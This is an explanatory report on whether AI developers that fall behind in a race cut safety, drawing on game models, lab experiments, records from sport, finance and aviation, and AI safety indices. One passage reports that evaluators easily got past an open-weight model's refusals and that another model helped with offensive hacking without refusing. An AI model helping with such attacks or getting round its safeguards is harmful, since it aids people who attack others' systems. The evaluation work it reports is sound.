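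Gan's simulations also omit the laggard's response, holding its safety effort fixed. In them, restricting the laggard's chips therefore always gains time without making it less careful. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a laggard that falls further behind may cut its safety spending, so a government that widens the gap could lose part of the benefit.

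## Experiments with people in races and contests

Models rest on assumptions about how developers choose, but experiments can show what people do when they are ahead or behind. In the experiment closest to an AI race, Fernández Domingos and Han had paid participants choose whether to develop an imaginary technology safely or unsafely. Experiments on patent races and other contests don't include that choice, but in some, the experimenters decide who starts ahead, which makes it easier to tell whether being ahead or behind changes how people behave.

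### An idealised AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and paired them anonymously. Each participant ran a company racing a competitor for "technological supremacy". In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which took them 1 step forward, and unsafe development, which took them 1.5. They could see each other's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The participant with the most steps won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied participants split it.

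Participants also earned a small amount each round: 1 unit each if both chose the safe move and 2 each if both chose the unsafe one. If their choices differed, the unsafe participant earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. An unsafe move therefore paid 1.4 units more than a safe one, whatever the rival did, but it also raised the risk of a setback that would wipe out everything the participant had earned in the race. As in the race game described earlier, this risk was proportional to the participant's share of unsafe moves. For a participant who was always unsafe, it was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Only participants who won or tied could suffer a setback.

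The table shows the expected payoffs, in units, for a race of average length, which is nine rounds.

| Participant and rival | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always unsafe against an always safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always safe against an always unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 60 or 90 percent, a participant who must choose between these two strategies does best by matching the rival. But a participant can also be unsafe just once. Against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe move gives a lead of half a step, which is enough to win the whole prize. When the maximum risk is 60 percent, that move carries a risk of only about 7 percent and raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 103.

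### What the participants chose

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected participants to be safer when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected a participant's general attitude to risk to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time in both groups. To measure attitudes to risk, the experimenters had asked each participant to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. Participants' picks did not predict how often they were unsafe in the race.

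Fernández Domingos and Han then added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time, significantly more than the other groups. The difference was no longer significant in regressions, which estimate how several factors together relate to a choice. The comparison is also weaker because the experimenters ran this group later, and 69 percent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 percent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent. However, nationality had no significant link with unsafe choices.

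Payoffs can't easily explain why people played unsafe so often at a maximum risk of 90 percent. In Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, unsafe play almost disappears at that level if successful strategies spread strongly. But the model fits the data best when imitation is so weak that developers copy a strategy earning 50 units more only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for one that earns the same. The model can therefore reproduce the averages, but mostly by including a lot of noise.

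### Whether falling behind made participants less careful

After the registered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han explored how participants responded to events during the race. They analysed 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onward. In their main regressions, the rival's previous choice was the strongest predictor of a participant's choice. A participant who would otherwise choose the unsafe option half the time would choose it about 70 percent of the time after the rival did.

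The evidence on position is weaker than the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, suggests. In regressions that give position the same effect in every situation, participants who were further ahead were slightly, but not significantly, more likely to be unsafe. Other regressions let the effect depend on what both participants did in the previous round. The next table converts these regressions' results into percentages for a participant who is one step ahead and would be unsafe half the time when level with the other participant. The second column of results accounts for whether the participant's first move of the race was unsafe. The third comes from the preregistered type of regression, which allows some pairs to be generally more unsafe than others.

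| Previous round | Ignoring first move | Including first move | Preregistered regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 44% | 43% | 43% |
| Participant unsafe, rival safe | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Participant safe, rival unsafe | 49% | 48% | 53% |
| Both unsafe | 56% | 55% | 57% |

Being ahead clearly goes with more caution only when both participants have just been safe. Even that result is statistically significant only in the middle column (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), where p is just under the usual limit of 0.05. In the other two columns, p is 0.113 and 0.064. After a participant's own unsafe move, a bigger lead goes with more unsafe play. Participants were unsafe in 58 percent of their decisions overall, so both were safe in only a minority of rounds.

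The importance of the rival's previous choice also depends on the regression. In the main regressions, participants were much more likely to act unsafely if both players had done so in the previous round than if both had acted safely. In the preregistered regression, there is almost no difference between these two cases, the link with the rival's choice is no longer significant (p = 0.057), and the participant's own previous choice is the strongest predictor. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore be due to some pairs being less safe throughout. But the preregistered regression could also understate imitation, because two participants who kept copying an early unsafe move would look like a generally unsafe pair.

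### Why the results don't establish a cause

In this race, a participant can get ahead only by making more unsafe moves than the rival, and a one-step lead means having made exactly two more. Fernández Domingos and Han report that winners tended to be unsafe more often than losers, but the rules guarantee this whenever there is a single winner. A participant's position therefore can't be separated from both participants' earlier moves.

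Position depends on both participants' earlier moves, which can hide an effect of position or create a false one. If one participant is habitually unsafe and the other habitually safe, the first gets ahead and stays unsafe, so leaders look less careful even though neither participant responds to position. If participants instead respond to how often their rival has been unsafe over the whole race, a participant who is behind has faced more unsafe moves and so makes more of them. This retaliation looks like a fear of falling behind. Controlling for the first move removes part of the first problem. For the second, the regressions include the rival's latest move but not the earlier ones.

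Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their regressions don't isolate the effect of one round's action on the next. They also tested several versions, so one result just below the significance threshold could easily be due to chance. The experimenters could have separated the effect of position from that of past behaviour by giving one randomly chosen participant a head start.

### Who suffers the setback

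The rules also give participants who are behind a reason to be less careful that is unrelated to catching up. A participant who is certain to lose can't suffer a setback, so each unsafe move brings an extra 1.4 units at no risk. A participant who is certain to win a nine-round race has about 110 units at stake. If the maximum risk is 90 percent, one more unsafe move adds 10 percentage points of risk, for an expected loss of about 11 units. If the maximum is 10 percent, the expected loss is about 1.2 units, slightly less than the 1.4-unit gain. Even if falling behind did make participants less careful, they might have been collecting the extra money rather than trying to catch up.

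The setback harms only the developer that suffers it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm both. A shared risk makes a laggard more careful only if it would keep something after losing, but the loser of this race keeps only about 5 to 18 units, while a winner can earn more than 120. Enmity is therefore high, and sharing the risk might not make laggards much more careful. An experiment on shared catastrophe would also need to vary how much the loser keeps.

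### Races in which the experimenters choose the leader

Kassab and Xie assigned starting positions in their patent-race experiment. In 470 laboratory races, 94 participants competed in pairs to reach 16 points and win 20 units. In each round, a participant could invest nothing, 0.2 units for 1 point, or 0.8 units for 2 points. If both invested, each gained an extra point, which represents what firms learn from each other. Some races started level, and in others one participant started 2 or 4 points ahead. Each participant started ahead in some races and behind in others, so differences between starting leaders and starting laggards can't be due to different people playing those roles.

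Kassab and Xie measured effort as the number of points a participant bought in a round. In the patent-race theory described earlier, a competitor who is at least two points behind quits. Starting leaders won about 95 percent of their races, but most races were more competitive than the theory predicts.

| Position at the start of a round | Average effort in long races | Average effort in short races |
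|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Leader | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Laggard | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Participants who were behind made less effort on average than those who were ahead, as the discouragement effect predicts, but many did not quit. These averages include leads gained during the race as well as starting leads, so they are weaker evidence that position affects effort than the results by starting position.

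Laggards became more discouraged with practice. In sessions that went from long races to short ones, their average effort fell from 1.10 to 0.95. In sessions with the opposite order, it fell from 0.97 to 0.59. Because effort fell in both orders, experience rather than race length seems to have been responsible. Real developers may never get that practice, because they can't repeat a race to build a decisive technology with the same rivals and rules.

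In this experiment, a laggard that keeps investing also speeds up the leader. In a long race, a leader who has a two-point head start and buys 1 point a round needs 14 rounds to finish if the laggard doesn't invest, but only 7 if the laggard does. Laggards bought about one more point after rounds in which the two players had learned from each other than after other rounds. This could mean that this learning encourages laggards to stay in the race, but it happened only in rounds when both players invested, so the laggards who benefited were also the ones who had not given up.

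The other patent-race results are mixed. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Zizzo reported that leaders did not make extra effort, as mentioned earlier, and that a wider gap did not bring the race closer to a monopoly for the leader. Participants who were level invested more near the finish, but investment generally rose with progress, so being level may not have been the reason. Luck affected progress in that race, whereas each investment in Kassab and Xie's race had a known result. A laggard who can hope for a lucky round has more reason to continue, though the theory Zizzo tested already allowed for luck.

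Two other experiments that Kassab and Xie summarise suggest that the gap affects cooperation as well as effort. In Silipo's 2005 experiment, participants could choose their research investment together or separately. They were more likely to cooperate at first if they started level, but stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. In a 2018 experiment by Aghion and colleagues, stronger competition in the product market increased research investment by level firms and decreased it by laggards. Neither result is about safety, but the first suggests that rivals who cooperate at first may find it hardest to continue near the end of the race.

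### Gambling to catch up

In the patent races, a laggard must pay for every attempt to catch up. In some tournaments, participants instead choose how much risk to take, and the only downside of a gamble is the chance of a bad result. A laggard who would lose anyway therefore has little reason to avoid gambling. Fernández Domingos and Han report that participants in earlier tournament experiments often took more risk when they were unlikely to win and when the winner took most of the rewards.

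In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) studied two-person tournaments in which one participant may have a lead and both choose at the same time between a safe and a risky strategy. In their model, the choice depends heavily on the size of the lead and on whether the two participants' risky strategies tend to succeed or fail together. Their laboratory participants mostly behaved as the model predicted.

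An invented example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose the leader is half a point ahead. The safe strategy leaves a participant's score unchanged, while the risky one raises or lowers it by 1 point with equal probability. If only the laggard gambles, it wins half the time. If both gamble and their results always match, the leader always wins. If both gamble and their results are independent, the laggard wins one time in four, when its gamble succeeds and the leader's fails. A leader who expects the laggard to gamble therefore does better by gambling too, especially if the results are likely to match. But if the leader is 1.5 points ahead, it can't lose if it plays safe.

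Being ahead is thus a reason for caution only if the lead is larger than what the laggard could gain by gambling. With a narrow lead, a leader may take a risk because its rival is likely to. AI developers' risks might be linked if both skipped the same tests on systems built with similar methods. But a participant whose gamble fails in these tournaments can only lose the contest, while an AI developer that copied a rival's dangerous shortcut might protect its lead and add a second possible source of disaster.

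Laggards seem discouraged in some experiments and reckless in others, partly because they have to pay for effort in the former and can gamble for free in the latter. A developer that cuts safety to catch up faces a mix of the two, since skipping tests saves money but staying in the race still requires chips and researchers. If it can't afford those, skipping tests won't keep it in the race.

### Making unequal contests more even

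*A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2015) reviews experiments on three types of contest, including contests between unequal players. In a Tullock contest, each player's chance of winning typically equals that player's share of total effort. In an all-pay auction, the player who makes the most effort always wins. In a rank-order tournament, the best performance wins, and performance can depend on luck as well as effort. A small advantage in effort decides an all-pay auction but only improves the odds in a Tullock contest. Models of an AI race also differ in how decisive a small advantage is.

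*Designing Contests Between Heterogeneous Contestants* (2020) tests whether rules that favour weaker players can keep them competing in an all-pay auction. The experimenters capped bids and used tie-breaking rules that favoured the weaker player. Both measures significantly reduced the discouragement effect.

In the standard theory of all-pay auctions, a limit on bids can raise the total amount bid. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to the stronger player and 50 to the weaker one, and that each pays its own bid whether it wins or loses. Without a limit, the stronger player bids 25 on average. The weaker one bids nothing half the time, and its overall average is 12.5. If neither may bid more than 20 and a coin toss decides ties, both bid 20. The limit holds back the stronger player but gives the weaker one an even chance of winning, so total bids rise from an average of 37.5 to 40.

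In an AI race, a limit on speed could likewise encourage a laggard that had almost given up, and total effort could then rise even though the leader was going more slowly. The race might become safer if the laggard put its new effort into testing and security. If it worked on capability instead, the leader would have a closer rival, and models in which narrow gaps lead to lower safety would predict more danger. Auction bids can't show which would happen, because players choose only how much to spend and can't spend on safety.

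## Records from sport, finance and aviation

Athletes, fund managers and manufacturers compete for much higher stakes than the participants in most experiments, and public records show some of their choices. In sport and finance, researchers can see who is ahead and estimate how much risk each competitor takes. In aviation and other industries, they can count accidents and injuries, but they usually relate these to a firm's finances rather than to how far it trails a rival.

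### Weightlifters close to a medal

Weightlifters must announce the weight they will attempt, so researchers can observe the risk an athlete chooses separately from the result. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) used these announcements to study 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Each athlete has three attempts at each of two types of lift, and the heaviest successful lift of each type counts toward the score. A heavier lift adds more to the score, but one extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1 percentage point.

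The table shows how much higher athletes' announcements were at various ranks than they would have been in first place. The estimates compare each athlete's attempts within a single competition.

| Rank before the attempt | Extra weight announced |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.40 kg |
| 3rd | 0.50 kg |
| 4th | 0.74 kg |
| 6th | 0.89 kg |
| 10th | 0.77 kg |
| 13th | 0.56 kg |

After 17th place, the difference from first place is no longer statistically significant. An athlete's rank depends on earlier attempts, which can distort these estimates. When Genakos and Pagliero correct for this, the peak is still at sixth place but rises to at least 1.8 kg. For comparison, athletes add about 3 kg on average from one attempt to the next.

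Athletes just behind the leaders thus gamble more than either the leader or those far behind. They seem to respond to what they could gain. The largest differences between neighbouring ranks are between first and second place and between third and fourth, where the medals end. Compared with athletes who had close rivals on both sides, those who were close to the rival above them and well clear of the one below announced 1.2 kg more, and those in the opposite position announced 1.2 kg less.

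*Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts a similar pattern, in which a hostile laggard is most dangerous at an intermediate distance from the leader. But the peak at sixth place probably depends on there being three medals. In a race for one decisive prize, temptation might peak closer to the leader.

The lifting records provide stronger evidence that position affects risk than Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, where only the players' earlier choices determined who was ahead. A lifter's position also depends on whether lifts succeed, and it typically varies by about six places during a competition.

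However, adding 1.8 kg lowers the chance of success by only about 2 percentage points. At a given weight, athletes in sixth place were at least 10 points more likely to succeed than leaders, perhaps because leaders were under more pressure. The athletes who took more risk therefore failed less often, and counting only failed lifts would have wrongly suggested that the leaders took more risk. Counts of AI accidents could mislead in the same way if leaders and laggards differ in skill.

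### Fund managers behind at mid-year

Investors tend to move their money into the funds with the best results for the calendar year. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) explains that this gives a manager who is behind at mid-year an incentive to take more risk. A lucky second half could attract a lot of new money, while further losses would cost the manager comparatively little. Unlike a weightlifter, the manager is also risking other people's money.

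In *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) studied 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991. In the latter part of the year, the volatility of returns rose more for funds that had been behind at mid-year than for those that had been ahead. An analysis in the management magazine strategy+business of 12 years of fund results found that the pattern was much stronger in the last few years, as the media paid more attention to rankings.

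But a losing fund may become riskier even if its manager keeps the same shares, because low stock returns tend to precede higher volatility. Karoui and Meier (2015), in *Fund performance and subsequent risk*, make this point and use funds' holdings to separate such changes from managers' choices. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found the original pattern in monthly returns but not in daily ones, which allow more precise estimates of volatility.

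So it is uncertain whether managers who fell behind chose to gamble. Even if they did, comparing all the losers with all the winners can't show whether managers slightly behind took more risk than those far behind. The weightlifting records are better evidence on both points.

### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines can lower the risk of accidents by spending more on maintenance, training and newer aircraft. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident rates of 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their previous year's operating margins (the share of revenue left after operating costs). Rose allowed for differences in routes and experience, and for changes that affected all airlines.

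An increase of 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) in the margin was associated with about 7 percent fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, this would be a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The link is stronger when Rose compares each airline with its own average over time. This makes it less likely that the link arises only because some airlines had managers who were good at both profit and safety. Rose's coefficients from this comparison imply that the same increase in margin goes with about 19 percent fewer accidents at small airlines, 13 percent fewer at medium-sized ones and 5 percent fewer at large ones, though the last figure could easily be due to chance. Rose suggests that regulators may supervise the largest airlines more closely, which would leave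 the smaller ones more freedom to cut safety spending.

Madsen later studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when profits were close to an airline's target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. The chance of an accident was 7 percent lower for each 10 percent deviation from the target. Rose's model could not have revealed this pattern because in it accidents either always rise or always fall as profits increase.

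An airline that would otherwise just miss a target may be able to reach it by saving a little on safety. A weightlifter close behind a rival is similarly tempted to add a little weight. But Madsen compares an airline's results with its own recent results, so the comparison does not show how airlines respond to being behind a competitor.

### Injuries when firms gain or lose cash

Profits and accidents may also share a cause that changes over time, and comparing an airline with its own average would not account for it. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) therefore looked for events that changed firms' finances for reasons unrelated to safety. They studied injuries at about 25,000 US workplaces between 2002 and 2009.

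Cohn and Wardlaw first found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's ratio of debt to assets was associated with 5.6 percent more injuries the following year. Injuries were not associated with higher debt afterwards, which makes it less likely that the costs of injuries caused the debt. They then studied three events in which some firms gained or lost cash. For each event, they compared those firms' workplaces with similar workplaces at firms that did not gain or lose cash. The table gives the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow.

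| Event | Firms affected | Change in injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax cut in 2004 on profits brought home | Firms with foreign profits, which gained cash | 8.7% fewer | The size of the gain is an estimate |
| Credit crisis of 2007–08 | Firms with a lot of debt due, which lost cash | 11.9% more | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
| Oil price changes, 2002–09 | Oil companies' other businesses, which gained cash when prices rose | 8.4% fewer | Only 19 affected companies |

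The figure for the credit crisis should probably be lower, since the paper's coefficient and cash-flow estimate give about 9 percent. Each result is open to doubt, but a single hidden cause is unlikely to explain all three, because different firms gained or lost cash in each event.

*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces also become less safe when creditors push a firm to cut costs after it breaks the terms of a loan. But Cohn, Guo and Wang (2022) found no link between financing constraints and employers' rates of COVID infection in 2020, although employers with more injuries before the pandemic also had more infections.

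### Lack of money and the cost of delay

The studies of airlines and workplace injuries measure only the effect of a company's finances. A company that is short of money isn't necessarily behind a rival, or vice versa. A close rival creates a different pressure, because a company then loses more by delaying.

*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) uses records from US metal mines to separate two pressures on safety. When the price of a metal rises, a mine that produces it has more money for safety, but it also loses more income whenever it interrupts production for training or repairs. The estimates imply that a 10 percent price increase leads to about 1.5 percent more injuries per full-time worker and that inspectors find about 1.3 percent more violations of safety rules.

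A mine's injury rate falls, however, when the price rises for a different metal that its owner produces at another mine. The owner can share the extra income between its mines, but the first mine has no new reason to hurry.

These mines sell at world prices and are not racing one another, so the results do not show how a firm behaves when it is behind in a race. But they suggest why more money may not make an AI developer safer. If investors provide the money because the prize has become more valuable, the developer can afford more safety work but also loses more from each month of delay.

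### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing was behind its rival Airbus when it began the 737 MAX, but it made a profit in every year of the project. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with engines that used about 15 percent less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, a long-standing Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets, half of them neos, and Boeing then decided to put new engines on its existing 737 instead. The first 737 MAX reached an airline in May 2017, about 16 months after the first A320neo.

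Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The US House transportation committee investigated, and its majority staff published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in 2020. They concluded that competition with the Airbus A320neo had put Boeing under great pressure to cut costs and stay on schedule. For example, managers cut thousands of hours from planned testing and simulator work.

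Competition also affected pilot training. Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to move to the MAX without simulator sessions, which are expensive. It agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by $1 million per aircraft if the regulator required the sessions.

The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed it down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In 2016 Boeing made the software more powerful so that it would also work at low speeds. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012. Boeing also got the regulator's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In both crashes, false sensor readings caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly.

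The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from several countries, found that the FAA did not fully understand MCAS and reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees doing this work. But a committee that advised the US Department of Transportation concluded in 2020 that certifying the MAX as a new type of aircraft would not have made it safer.

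Rivalry with Airbus helps explain why Boeing chose a modified 737, set a tight schedule and tried to avoid simulator training. It explains less well why MCAS relied on one sensor, because the aircraft already had two and Boeing had used two for similar software on a military tanker.

Other failures had little to do with Airbus. Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the first crash, including a miscalibrated replacement sensor, poor maintenance records and the crew's response, as well as Boeing's design. After that crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the fix.

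The 737 MAX is therefore evidence that a wealthy company that has fallen behind can compromise safety to catch up, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Investigators examined the project closely because it ended in disaster, and other hurried projects may have ended safely. The crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion, so it had a strong financial reason to prevent them but seems to have underestimated the danger.

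### Measuring risk without repeated accidents

Rose's data include nearly 1,000 accidents, but the link between accidents and profits became unclear when Rose divided the data into shorter periods. Researchers can't measure the risk of an AI catastrophe in the same way, because there are few leading developers and a single catastrophe could end the race.

Researchers could study less serious failures instead. Rose also examined hazardous incidents that did not cause serious injury or substantial damage. Small and medium-sized airlines reported fewer of these when they were more profitable, but large airlines reported more. Safety-conscious airlines may report a larger share of their incidents, so a high count can reflect more danger or more complete reporting. AI developers' incident reports have the same weakness unless outsiders can check what each developer leaves out.

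Shared risk could also make AI laggards with low enmity more careful than these records suggest. A failed lift helps an athlete's rivals, and when an airline has a crash, its competitors can keep flying.

However, aviation safety also improves because people learn from accidents. After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors. AI developers might have no chance to correct their mistakes after a catastrophe.

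## How leading and trailing AI developers have behaved

AI developers are hard to rank because the best released model changes every few weeks. They also differ in money, home country, culture and whether they let others download their models, and any of these differences could explain why some take more precautions than others.

### Who is ahead, and by how much

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score for each AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and no later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Globaia, a website that charts the same index, counts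 12 changes in the leading company, so some models probably lost first place to a newer one from the same company.

The gaps between groups of developers are longer. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In May, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap.

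*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open-weight and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a longer test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. Open-weight models had been 6 to 10 months behind in AISI's internal tests through most of 2025, so the gap in hacking ability seems to have narrowed.

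All these figures are raw leads, which may not reflect a recent jump in ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI has observed. GLM-5.2 matched models from February, before the jump, so it was probably further behind the best closed models than a four-month lag suggests. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and it failed the hardest levels of a test built on 41 real software flaws.

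The general gap may also be larger than Epoch's four months. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers are less able to prepare for, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would put the gap closer to eight months, the top of the four-to-eight-month range in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Private tests could exaggerate the gap if outside services ran the open-weight models badly. These comparisons also leave out developers' newest models, which are used internally before outsiders can test them.

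### Leads of weeks and leads of months

In most theoretical models of an AI race, one developer stays ahead unless it slows down or a trailing developer takes a risk. The leading US companies instead take turns having the best released model, which does not necessarily mean that they overtake each other in research. Suppose two companies' research is always equally advanced, and each releases a model every 14 weeks, seven weeks after its rival. If each new model is slightly better than the rival's latest, each company has the best released model for seven weeks at a time.

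These companies are therefore close to level, which is where the 2013 model predicts the least safety. But a company that expects to lose first place for only a few weeks, until its next release, risks losing some customers by delaying rather than losing the race, so it has less reason to cut safety than a developer in the model. The pressure to cut safety would grow if developers came to believe that the next lead could be permanent, for example because AI had begun to speed up AI research.

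This group's lead over Chinese and open-weight developers is closer to what the race models describe, and it is long enough to allow a short delay. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model by six weeks, nearly as long as the median stay at the top of Epoch's index. The same delay would cut a four-month raw lead to about two and a half months if the trailing developer moved at the leader's usual pace. A country may therefore be able to delay and stay ahead, even if none of its companies wants to delay first.

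### Safety scores by rank

The broadest comparison of safety practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from published documents, test results, news reports and a survey of the companies, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+), weighting the indicators as they saw fit. One of the experts, Robert Trager, co-wrote several of the models described earlier. A company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas.

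| Developer | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | 2.01 | C+ | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D- | F | No |
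| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

The three companies with the highest scores have also built most of the leading models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) found the same divide between these three and the rest. This evidence suggests that leading developers take more precautions than trailing ones, although even Anthropic earned only a C+ overall.

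The Future of Life Institute's index mostly measures what companies disclose. The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores, and answering it is one of the indicators. A company that tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing would score badly. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what the companies claim and often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice.

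According to the detailed findings, no company, including the leaders, had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a fully independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. An outside test before public release comes too late if the main danger comes from models inside the company.

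### Safeguards at the same level of capability

A laggard with weaker models may need fewer precautions, so it is fairer to compare the laggard today with the leader when its models had similar abilities. AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is close to Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for each later model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Z.ai has published no safety framework, and the index gives it an F for risk assessment. The comparison is rough because AISI matched the models only on hacking, but it suggests that Z.ai's weaker models don't fully explain the difference in safety practices.

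Direct tests support the same conclusion. AISI reports that safeguards hardly hindered its testing of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI easily got past the refusals. In the joint test with CAISI, Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without refusing. These tests measure the model's behavior, so unlike the index, they do not depend on what the company publishes.

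However, neither test shows that falling behind made the trailing developers careless. Any company that releases a model's weights, whatever its rank, can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can often undo the training that makes the model refuse requests. The loss of these safeguards also makes a trailing open-weight model more dangerous than its rank implies. AISI treats the gap as the time defenders have to prepare before today's best hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards.

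### Explanations other than rank

Differences in wealth do not explain the scores well. Meta is far richer than Anthropic but scores half as much, and Google DeepMind does not score higher than OpenAI despite Google's wealth. A small company such as Mistral may struggle to pay for extensive testing, but it also has not published a safety framework or a whistleblower policy, which would cost little.

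Country better predicts which companies have published safety frameworks, since all five US-owned companies have and none of the other four has. The Future of Life Institute links the recent framework updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. But the US-owned companies' scores range from 0.65 to 2.66, a spread about twice the gap between the US average of 1.78 and the Chinese average of 0.74. Mistral has the lowest score despite being based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI laws.

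Four of the five companies at the bottom are known for open-weight models, so open release fits the pattern almost as well as rank does. The fifth, xAI, keeps its main models closed and still fails. Open release also can't explain low governance grades, because a company can protect whistleblowers whether or not it publishes its models' weights.

The remaining explanation, company culture, is the hardest to test. Between the two latest editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Reviewers credited Meta with a fuller framework and more testing, while xAI failed to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition. Such changes within half a year suggest that managers' decisions matter, since a company's country and wealth rarely change so fast. But a company's written rules can differ from its culture, and reviewers gave Meta credit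 for its whistleblowing policy while marking it down for suppressing dissent.

Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations statistically, and the top three combine high capability, US ownership, closed models and large safety teams. The causation could also be reversed, because a reputation for safety may help a company get ahead by attracting researchers and customers. In a November essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recruits had chosen the company for a particular responsible practice, and that its rivals then became more interested in that practice.

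### Policies that depend on rivals

Some written policies are useful evidence because they set out what a company will do when it is ahead and when it isn't. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with commitments that depend on competitors.

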